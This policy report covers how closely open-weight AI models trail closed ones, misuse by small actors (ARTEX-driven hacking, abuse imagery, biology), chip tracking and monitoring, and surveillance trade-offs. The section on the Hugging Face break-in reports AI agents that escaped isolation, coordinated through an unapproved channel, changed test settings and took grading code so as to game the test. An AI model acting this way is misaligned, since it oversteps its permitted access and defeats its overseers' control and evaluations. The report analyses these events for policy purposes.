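Models for a gaming card have to be much smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best such models matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate was for an Nvidia RTX 5090, a card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI allowed about 9 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens and the software that runs the model, and calculated that the remaining memory could hold around 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

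The lag varied by test. It was about 6 months on an index that combined several tests, 7 months on two sets of exam questions, and 12 months on a ranking based on people's preferences between answers. Epoch AI warned that small models are more likely than large ones to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

Long tasks also need more memory. Storing 20,000 tokens of reasoning would alone take up about 15 gigabytes, reducing the largest model that fits to roughly 25 billion parameters. Owners can move part of a bigger model into the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

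That estimate is now more than a year old, and Epoch AI lists no later one for consumer hardware, but its index allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters and would fit on the same card at 4 bits, scored 144.9 in February 2026. That was still below the 147.3 that OpenAI's closed model o3 had scored ten months earlier, in April 2025. Qwen's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, and it comes from a version hosted by Alibaba, which may work better than a copy compressed to fit on a gaming card. Still, the comparison suggests that the lag had not shortened much since 2025.

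### Unreleased models and abilities that have not spread yet

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release or announcement, so they leave out the time when only the developer has it. Epoch AI and Raschka both acknowledge that the true lag may therefore be longer than their figures.

That extra time does not help defenders who have not heard of the model. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had about five months to prepare before GLM-5.3 arrived. If a company had first kept the same ability secret for two months, the lag would have been seven months, but the defenders would still have had only five to prepare.

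Most estimates also look backward, measuring how long ago a closed model reached the level of a given open-weight model. Governments and defenders usually need to know when small actors will have today's frontier abilities, and nobody can measure that until it has happened. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model on the index that Raschka uses was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The 93-day lag describes how recently a closed model reached 337, so it does not show that an open-weight model will reach 368 within 93 days.

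The difference matters most after a sudden jump. In July 2026, a backward-looking estimate of a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 was accurate, but no open-weight model had yet come close to the abilities that appeared in April. AISI warned at the time that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. GLM-5.3 later partly repeated it, after a delay similar to the earlier ones. This gives some support for using past lags to plan ahead, but it is only one case.

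### A range for each group

Taken together, the evidence supports these rough ranges for late 2026:

| What the small actor can run | Likely lag | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight model | 3 to 7 months | General indexes at the lower end, hacking tests at the upper end |
| A model that fits on one older eight-chip server | 5 to 7 months | Kimi K2.6 and Ergo on general ability, GLM-5.3 on hacking |
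| A model that fits on one gaming card | 9 to 15 months | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate and the rough check with Qwen 3.5 Flash, with an allowance for tuning to tests |

The range for gaming cards is the least certain because the hacking tests described above used models far too large for such hardware. All three ranges describe when a model first does about as well as an older frontier model on tests. Small actors may not be able to use such a model reliably for hard tasks until later.

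Better measurement would start with a fixed set of private tasks in each dangerous field, including some that take a skilled person days. Testers would run the best closed model, the best open-weight model, and the best models that fit on a single server and on a gaming card, with the last two in the compressed form people would use. Each model would get the same generous budget in dollars. Testers would record when a model in each of these four categories first completed a task at least half the time, and how much each success cost. Developers would also have to disclose when their internal models first passed the same test.

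## What harm have small actors done, compared with large developers?

Small actors can now run models about as good as the frontier models of several months ago, but it is hard to find out how they use them. A company that hosts a model has customer records that police can request after a crime, but someone who runs a model on their own hardware leaves no such records. Misuse of hosted models is therefore easier to count, and a shortage of reported cases involving local models is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

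### How little computing a harmful campaign needs

When records are missing, researchers can instead calculate what small actors could do. Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organisation, did this in *Small models, big threats* (2026) for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on a good home computer.

Puri used the test results of more than 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each model's score was its average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and other skills. For each date, Puri took the models that had reached a given score and found the size at or below which the smallest quarter of them fell. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025. A score of 35% was respectable, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. Puri cautions that developers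 may have tuned some models to these tests, which would make small models look more capable than they are.

Puri then simulated four harmful campaigns and used real cases to keep their scale realistic.

| Campaign | Real case | What the models had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against a company | Ubiquiti, which lost more than $46 million in 2015 | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees |
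| Political disinformation | 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 short posts |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs | About 100,000 images |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Telephone scams that imitate a relative or friend | Spoken replies within a second or two |

Puri measured the computing needed for each piece of text, image or speech on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and added up the measurements. Puri repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions about model size, text length and campaign duration, and raised the highest estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulation left out, such as research on the victims. Even then, ten V100s had more computing power than any of the four campaigns needed. Puri found that a buyer could get ten on eBay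 for thousands of dollars.

Puri argues that lowering compute thresholds would not solve this, because each of five ordinary business and academic workloads needed more computing than any of the campaigns. The table shows Puri's estimates, in FLOP, for the workloads. It also includes a rough figure for the disinformation campaign, calculated with the inference rule (2 × parameters × tokens) and Puri's ranges for model size and post length.

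| Workload | Compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-seat call centre's calls for 8 hours | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| **Writing the posts for the disinformation campaign** | **10^16 to 6 × 10^17** |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
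| Training a recommendation system once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

On these figures, the disinformation campaign needs more computing than the call centre or the email filter, so Puri's claim about all five workloads seems too strong. The policy conclusion still holds, because a threshold low enough to cover even the largest version of the campaign would also cover routine work in biology and online retail. That version uses less than a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold, and one H100 could do the arithmetic in 25 minutes.

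The study measures how much computing a campaign needs, not whether the campaign would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, but cites some supporting evidence. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people spotted fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But a well-written email is not enough to make someone transfer money. The simulated email fraud also assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts it needs, which may be the hardest part.

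Criminals defrauded Ubiquiti in 2015 without a modern language model, so a lack of computing did not hold them back. AI mainly saves such criminals labour. Puri's figures show that this saving is available to almost anyone, but they do not measure how many more crimes result.

### Hacking with cheap models

The clearest recent evidence of harm comes from hacking. Much of it involves ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model break into computer systems with little human help. Its developer published it in the summer of 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, links it to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. The alert first said that another attack, which affected customers of a cloud backup service,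 had given access to more than 2,250 further organisations' systems, but a later copy, in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins".

ARTEX has no model of its own, so an attacker installs the program and connects it to an outside provider's model. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which posed few obstacles. Most of these attacks therefore probably ran on hosted models, and the provider should have records of them. But a provider in another country may not share those records with the victim's police. Some attackers may also have run DeepSeek's published weights on their own servers, and the FBI's alert does not estimate how many did.

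The British cyber agency's report of 24 November describes a similar mixture. According to Martin, it attributes the attackers' low costs largely to free hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without permission. The developer of a resold model can see the requests, but they appear under the reseller's account and may not be traceable to the attacker. The agency's phrase "open models" could refer to models running on the attacker's own hardware or on a hosting company's.

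The attacks also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, so defenders can detect them fairly easily. The agency thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. It warns that future hacking programs may be stealthier.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the bureau did not name the attackers. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. Investigators recognise these attacks by signs such as rapid decisions and quick changes to failed requests. The signs are the same whether the model runs in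 a cloud company's data centre or on the attacker's own computer.

Both criminals and states use ARTEX, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). A state is also harder to identify when it uses the same free program and cheap models as everyone else. Counts of AI-enabled attacks include attacks by states, so they overstate what small actors have done.

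Misuse reports from AI companies have the opposite bias. Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

The attack software has proved as hard to withdraw as model weights. ARTEX's developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it. Researchers later found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Some of these panels may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes panels that attackers keep behind firewalls.

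### Sexual abuse images

Local models probably matter more for child sexual abuse images than for hacking. The closest thing to official data comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and works to remove them. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos from 2025 that IWF analysts judged to show realistic abuse. Videos rose most steeply, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most extreme legal category.

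The charity also found more still images, with 6,310 in the first half of 2026 compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Offenders can train models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in those photographs again.

These figures cover only the material the charity finds, which depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so they do not measure how much exists. They also do not separate images made on an offender's own computer from those made through an online service, because a finished image does not normally show where the model ran.

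There are still good reasons to suspect local models. The IWF notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, the year the number of videos jumped. Puri's calculations show that image models are small enough to run on a home computer, and an offender who uses one this way avoids the filters and records of a hosted service.

People downloaded DeepNude, a program they ran themselves, more than 95,000 times in the first week, according to Puri, and copies stayed online after the original disappeared.

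### Biology

A biological attack could kill far more people than any of these crimes, but the evidence on how much AI would help an attacker comes from experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet.

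AI made no significant difference to the trial's main result, the share of people who completed the core set of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

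The trial's participants used models available in mid-2025, which are now out of date. Newer ones may explain procedures better or notice more of a beginner's mistakes. Small actors can already use the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scores slightly higher on general tests than GPT-5, a model released as the trial was ending. Safeguards may not offset the added capability. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

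Trained biologists may get more help from specialised models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Training these models usually takes far too little compute to reach general compute thresholds. AlphaFold is an extremely small example, at about 10^20 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released with open weights in 2025, is one of the largest. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which by the usual rule means about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a fiftieth of California's.

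The 2023 US order, since revoked, addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded that threshold, but AlphaFold would not have. A lower limit for one field burdens fewer businesses than a lower limit for all AI. But it still uses size to estimate danger, and a small model that predicts one dangerous property well could be more useful to an attacker than a large one that covers all of biology.

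Someone still has to make and test the output of such tools, so they most help people who already have a laboratory. The trial with novices did not cover this group.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-documented serious incident at a large developer, the attackers were the developer's own AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when some of them broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR's investigation, reported in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

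OpenAI's own systems were also affected. On 19 July, according to the company, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

Unlike the hacking campaigns described above, which people chose to carry out, this attack on a company came from agents pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. The threat of prison may deter some criminals, but not an agent. Rules on who may download or buy access to a model would not have helped either, because OpenAI was using its own agents on its own computers.

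Because OpenAI controlled those computers, METR could study what the agents had done and why. If a small actor's agents had done the same on private hardware, investigators might have had only the traces left on the victim's network. OpenAI's records helped explain the attack but did not prevent it.

Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

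### Size, access or lack of oversight?

The size of an organisation does not explain these incidents well. People who make abuse images need only one computer, and ARTEX users can pay for a model by the token. Even the Hugging Face attack may not have needed a giant developer's resources. At the earlier estimate of 300 agents per rack for Kimi K2.6, 1,200 agents would take four racks, or 288 chips, which a well-funded company could rent, though OpenAI's agents may have needed more chips. Size probably matters more for how often rare failures occur, since a developer that constantly runs large groups of strong agents has more opportunities for failure.

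Access to AI tools explains much more of the harm done by small actors than of the harm done by large developers. Hacking with AI became common after both free attack programs and cheap, capable models became available, and abuse videos multiplied in the year that open video models spread. The timing alone does not show that access caused these harms, but the offenders in both cases needed the tools. Every developer has access to its own models, so access cannot explain why a particular developer loses control of its agents.

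Lack of oversight seems to fit all the cases, partly because almost any harm that nobody prevented can be called a failure of oversight. A fairer test would compare similar models under different controls, and the ARTEX attacks come close to that. ARTEX also works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, but attackers mostly chose DeepSeek. When SaferAI tested Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test, while GLM-5.2 refused none. This suggests that controls on hosted models push attackers elsewhere, although the price difference could explain part of their choice. Closed models also have weaknesses. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the developers can repair those.

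Poor oversight is therefore the most convincing explanation for the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI controlled the model, the computers and the test. A regulator could require OpenAI to isolate its agents properly and check that it had done so. For small actors, easy access explains more than poor oversight does, and oversight is weak largely because nobody is in a position to provide it. When an offender runs a model on a home computer, there is no equivalent company for a regulator to hold responsible.

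Small actors may also do more harm in the future than the record so far suggests. Open-weight models that can build complete attacks without human help have existed only since September 2026, and investigators often take months to work out who was behind a break-in.

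## Can small actors be monitored, and at what cost?

No provider oversees someone who runs a model on a home computer, but that person still has to get the hardware and the model from somewhere. Many harmful plans also require a purchase or an act that other people can notice. Governments and companies could look for small actors at each of these points.

| Where to look | What the observer learns | Which small actors it covers | Readiness in late 2026 | What it misses |
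|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registers | Who bought which advanced chips | Owners of servers and clusters | Sellers have records, but the US has no central register | Unreported resales, and what the chips do |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Owners of servers and clusters with recent chips | Working prototypes; Nvidia is developing a product | Who is using the chip and why; chips that are offline |
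| Cloud accounts | Who pays, for how many chips and hours | People who rent servers or clusters | Companies already do this for billing | Privately owned hardware, and usually the content of the work |
| Hosted-model accounts | What users ask and what the model answers | Anyone who uses a hosted model, on any device | Large developers already do this | Models on the user's own hardware |
| Sites that distribute weights | Which account or internet address downloaded a model | Anyone who downloads from the site | Possible now, but many downloads need no identification | Later copies, and what people do with them |
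| Purchases and acts outside the computer | An order for a dangerous material, a suspicious payment, an attempted break-in | Everyone, whatever model they use | Varies greatly by field | Harm that requires no purchase and has no immediate victim |

Determined people may avoid notice at any of these points, so a lack of warnings does not prove that nothing is happening.

### Chip sales and registers

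A chip register would record the serial number and owner of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing AI through its hardware and finds that a register needs engineering work but no new research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, which makes a register more practical.

Keeping the register accurate after the first sale is harder. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server builders, distributors and numerous small resellers around the world, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. American export law applies to foreign resellers too, but US officials usually need another government's help to see their records.

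Officials could check the register by visiting data centres, though this takes a lot of staff and does not always work. A 2026 indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check: officials pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This would barely disrupt a large data centre, which replaces faulty chips all the time. A small company with one eight-chip server might have to stop work unless the government lent it a replacement, as Avellar and Grunewald also propose.

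A register shows who could run a strong model but not who intends to misuse it, because a university laboratory, a start-up and a criminal group may all buy the same server.

### How a location check works

A location check uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. Manufacturers put a secret key in many recent data-centre chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

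No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

Greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Only half the response time counts towards the distance, because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 900 kilometres away, or 600 if the signal went through ordinary fibre. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

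A slow reply, such as one that takes 30 milliseconds, could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one next door on a badly configured network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence" because reply times can prove that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away. An honest owner with a poor connection may therefore fail the check and have to prove the chip's location in some other way.

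Several servers can narrow down a chip's location, because the chip must lie within the permitted distance of all of them. The precision depends on how close the nearest servers are. The same study, which identified rented chips by small physical differences instead of a built-in key, located them to within 79 kilometres where servers were close together and 298 kilometres where the nearest was farther away. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but far too coarse to find a particular building.

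The check can also reveal less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device that works out its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

Checking chips' locations is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari cites the same earlier study but gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Even $12.5 million would buy fewer than 400 H100s at their launch price. Engineers have tried a basic version of the check on the H100, and Nvidia plans to offer location checks first on its newer Blackwell chips.

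All this works only if the chip's key stays secret and the servers can be trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tamper-proof enclosures for existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The check also works only while a chip is running and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips that are being shipped or stored.

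### What US law would require

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Its main proposal, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The original May 2025 bill would have required location checks on covered chips within 180 days, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. It would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

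The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a weaker version in March 2026. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), it allows a year, and location checks are only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose. Another is "periodic" inspections, but Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice so that the owner has no time to prepare. The objection is sensible, and Avellar and Grunewald also favour surprise for their return requests.

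The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has no written confirmation.

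On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips. The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking rules have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the text.

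They would still reach few small actors. The March version covers only chips exported or transferred abroad, so it leaves out a server that an American buys and keeps at home. It defines the covered chips by their export-control class, which depends largely on performance. The most powerful gaming cards can fall into these classes, but a 2025 U.S. House draft would have let the Commerce Department limit the law to products marketed for AI data centres.

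Most consumer devices that people already own lack the built-in means of proving their identity that data-centre chips have, and nobody has a reliable list of who owns these devices. Even if a manufacturer could add a location check through an update, each owner would have to install it and keep the device online, and models can run offline.

A location check also shows which country a server is in but not who is using it, so a criminal who buys a server legally in a permitted country would pass every time.

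### Accounts and downloads

Cloud companies' billing records show more than a chip register does, and Ansari rates them as ready for regulators to use now. Companies could raise a warning when a customer's chip-hours approach a legal threshold. But customers can divide their work among several companies, and the records do not cover hardware that people own.

Past cloud reporting rules targeted users far larger than a small actor. The revoked 2023 US order applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s. The new defence bill would require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. Like identity checks on cloud customers, these licences would help establish who is renting the chips, but not whether a small customer was planning a crime.

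A company that hosts a model can see much more, because the requests pass through its computers. It can use software to search them for signs of hacking or weapons work, have staff review the suspicious ones, and close accounts. This monitoring covers both a person with a cheap laptop and a company with a large budget. But a customer's name may be false or belong to a reseller, and a harmful project can consist of requests that each look ordinary.

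This is also the most intrusive existing form of monitoring. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, debts and legal troubles. If a company stores these conversations to catch a few criminals, police may later demand them and thieves may steal them. The company can reduce the harm by quickly deleting conversations that raise no suspicion and requiring a court order before it hands over the rest. But deletion would leave it with less evidence if a crime came to light months later.

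Sites that distribute weights know much less about their users. They can record which account or internet address downloaded a model, and some developers already require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading. These records show which models someone took an interest in but not what they did with them, and most people who download a strong model have a harmless purpose.

A download record also goes out of date as soon as people start sharing the file, because a person who gets a copy from a friend does not appear in any record.

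### Purchases and acts outside the computer

Investigators can also watch for what a harmful plan requires instead of monitoring the model. Suppliers of biological materials and equipment can check their orders, as some DNA companies already do. Someone committing fraud has to receive money, and banks already look for suspicious payments. A hacker has to connect to the victim's network, where security software may detect the intrusion.

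This kind of monitoring covers every tier of small actor, including people who run a model offline at home. It also doesn't require deciding whether using a model makes an act suspicious, because an attempted break-in is a crime whatever software the attacker uses.

Monitoring works least well for crimes that need nothing from outside. An offender who makes abuse images on a home computer may not contact anyone until the images exist. Other crimes may leave traces too late for anyone to prevent the harm. A bank may learn of a fraudulent payment only after the money has left, and a hacking tool may finish an attack before a defender reads the warning.

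### False alarms

Suppose a government screens every owner of capable hardware. There are 10 million owners, and 100 of them are planning serious harm. The test catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

- Planners flagged = 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Innocent owners flagged = 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is planning harm. Innocent owners outnumber those planning harm by almost 100,000 to one, so even a test with a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. This is the base-rate problem: the rarer the thing a test looks for, the larger the share of its positive results that are false.

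If each flag takes ten hours to investigate, investigating all of them takes about a million hours, or a year's work for roughly 600 people. If the test runs every month and its errors are independent from month to month, it will wrongly flag about 1.1 million owners at least once in the first year.

The table compares this test with alternatives. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which investigators test only 5,000 people who have ordered a particular dangerous material, ten of whom are planning harm.

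| Method | Planners flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test of all 10 million owners | 99 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| A second, independent test of everyone flagged | 98 | 1,000 | 10 |
| One test with a false-alarm rate of 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| The original test, only on 5,000 buyers | 10 | 50 | 5 |

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's, but often they won't be. Both tests may flag a security researcher who runs hacking tools all day, or a biologist who studies dangerous viruses. The false alarms would fall mainly on people like these, some of whom do defensive work that society needs.

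The assumed accuracy is also generous. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training jobs on a computing cluster with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. Recognising training is much easier than telling a criminal's intentions from a hobbyist's, especially since harmful and ordinary tasks may need the same amount of computing.

Investigating people who make a suspicious purchase works better than investigating everyone who owns the hardware, because a larger share of the buyers are planning harm. In the example, one buyer in 500 is planning harm, compared with one hardware owner in 100,000, and the government examines 5,000 people instead of 10 million. This method misses planners who never place such an order, so it suits biological weapons better than hacking.

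### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A government might accept thousands of false alarms if one undetected person planning an attack could kill millions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what it would take to survive a technology that gave individuals this power.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom then imagines "easy nukes", a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common household materials.

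In that world, threats of punishment would not be enough. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever happens to them, or more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. He guesses that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, since nobody knows how many it would take to ruin civilisation. If a hundred are enough, cutting 8,000 to 4,000 would make little difference.

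The hypothesis itself says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
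- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

Changing everyone's motives is hardly possible, so states would need to watch people closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation. They would also need strong global governance, because if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

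Bostrom illustrates the first requirement with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they come in, and human officers review anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Bostrom considers it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He offers the danger as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and people would have to weigh it against the opposing reasons. He does not conclude that governments should build the Panopticon.

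### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The most serious objection is that governments would abuse such a system. Bostrom agrees that it could protect a dictator from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow people to try anything else. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing each official only the information they need to make a decision. A government could also build the system but leave it mostly switched off. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a frightened government from rushing into a worse one during a crisis.

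These safeguards would make casual misuse harder, but they depend on the independent bodies staying independent. Someone who seized control of the state might replace their members and take over a finished monitoring system. Bostrom admits that building the system creates this risk even if nobody intends to use it for oppression, but thinks the risk might be worth taking. A single superpower strong enough to impose its rules on everyone else would also, in theory, satisfy his argument, but people who worry about concentrated power want to avoid that outcome.

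Monitoring would also reduce privacy. People who think they are always being recorded may stop saying anything unusual, and those with unpopular beliefs or ways of life would be unable to hide them. Bostrom replies that software could blur intimate images and hide names and faces until an investigation needed them. He adds that near-certain detection could greatly reduce crime and allow milder punishments. But blurring does little to protect dissidents, because a hostile government would be looking for their opinions.

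It is also doubtful whether the system could work, mainly because of false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, officers around the world would still receive about 2.2 million false alarms a day. Cost and encryption are smaller obstacles. Bostrom points to the falling cost of cameras, data storage and AI analysis, and encryption would not stop the cameras from seeing what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

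Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The hardware test in the earlier example flags about a thousand innocent people for every plotter, so it would be too inaccurate even by that terrible standard.

Another reply is to build the surveillance system only once a black ball appears. Bostrom answers that building it would take many years, while the warning might be only days or hours. The warning may be longer for AI, since open-weight models have recently followed closed ones by several months. That might be enough time to strengthen checks on laboratories and suppliers, but not to set up worldwide surveillance.

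In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive over time, and warns that extreme cases make bad law. The harm small actors have done with AI so far supports his caution, since data theft and fraud are nowhere near the devastation that Bostrom says a "black ball" technology would cause. But a black ball could be the first of its kind, so the absence of a trend is only modest evidence that there won't be one.

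Current AI also differs from easy nukes because a biological attack still takes more than a model's instructions. Bostrom recommends starting with limited steps in fields like biology, including tracking important biological materials, background checks for some laboratory staff, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Unlike the Panopticon, which would affect everyone, these measures affect thousands of specialists and their suppliers.

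### Watching facilities and watching people

Monitoring a few dozen large data centres is a much smaller intrusion than monitoring millions of people. With 1,000 inspectors, a government could station 20 at each of 50 sites. If the same inspectors each visited two homes a day, they would need about 21 years to visit each of the 10 million hardware owners in the earlier example once.

The operator of a large data centre has lawyers, keeps business records and can challenge an inspector's decision in court. Inspection may expose its trade secrets and inconvenience its staff, but it chose to run a large commercial site. Someone who owns hardware at home has far fewer means of resisting, and a search may reveal their private messages, political opinions or medical questions. Nearly all such owners have done nothing wrong, and heavy surveillance could increase the danger by turning more people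 against the state.

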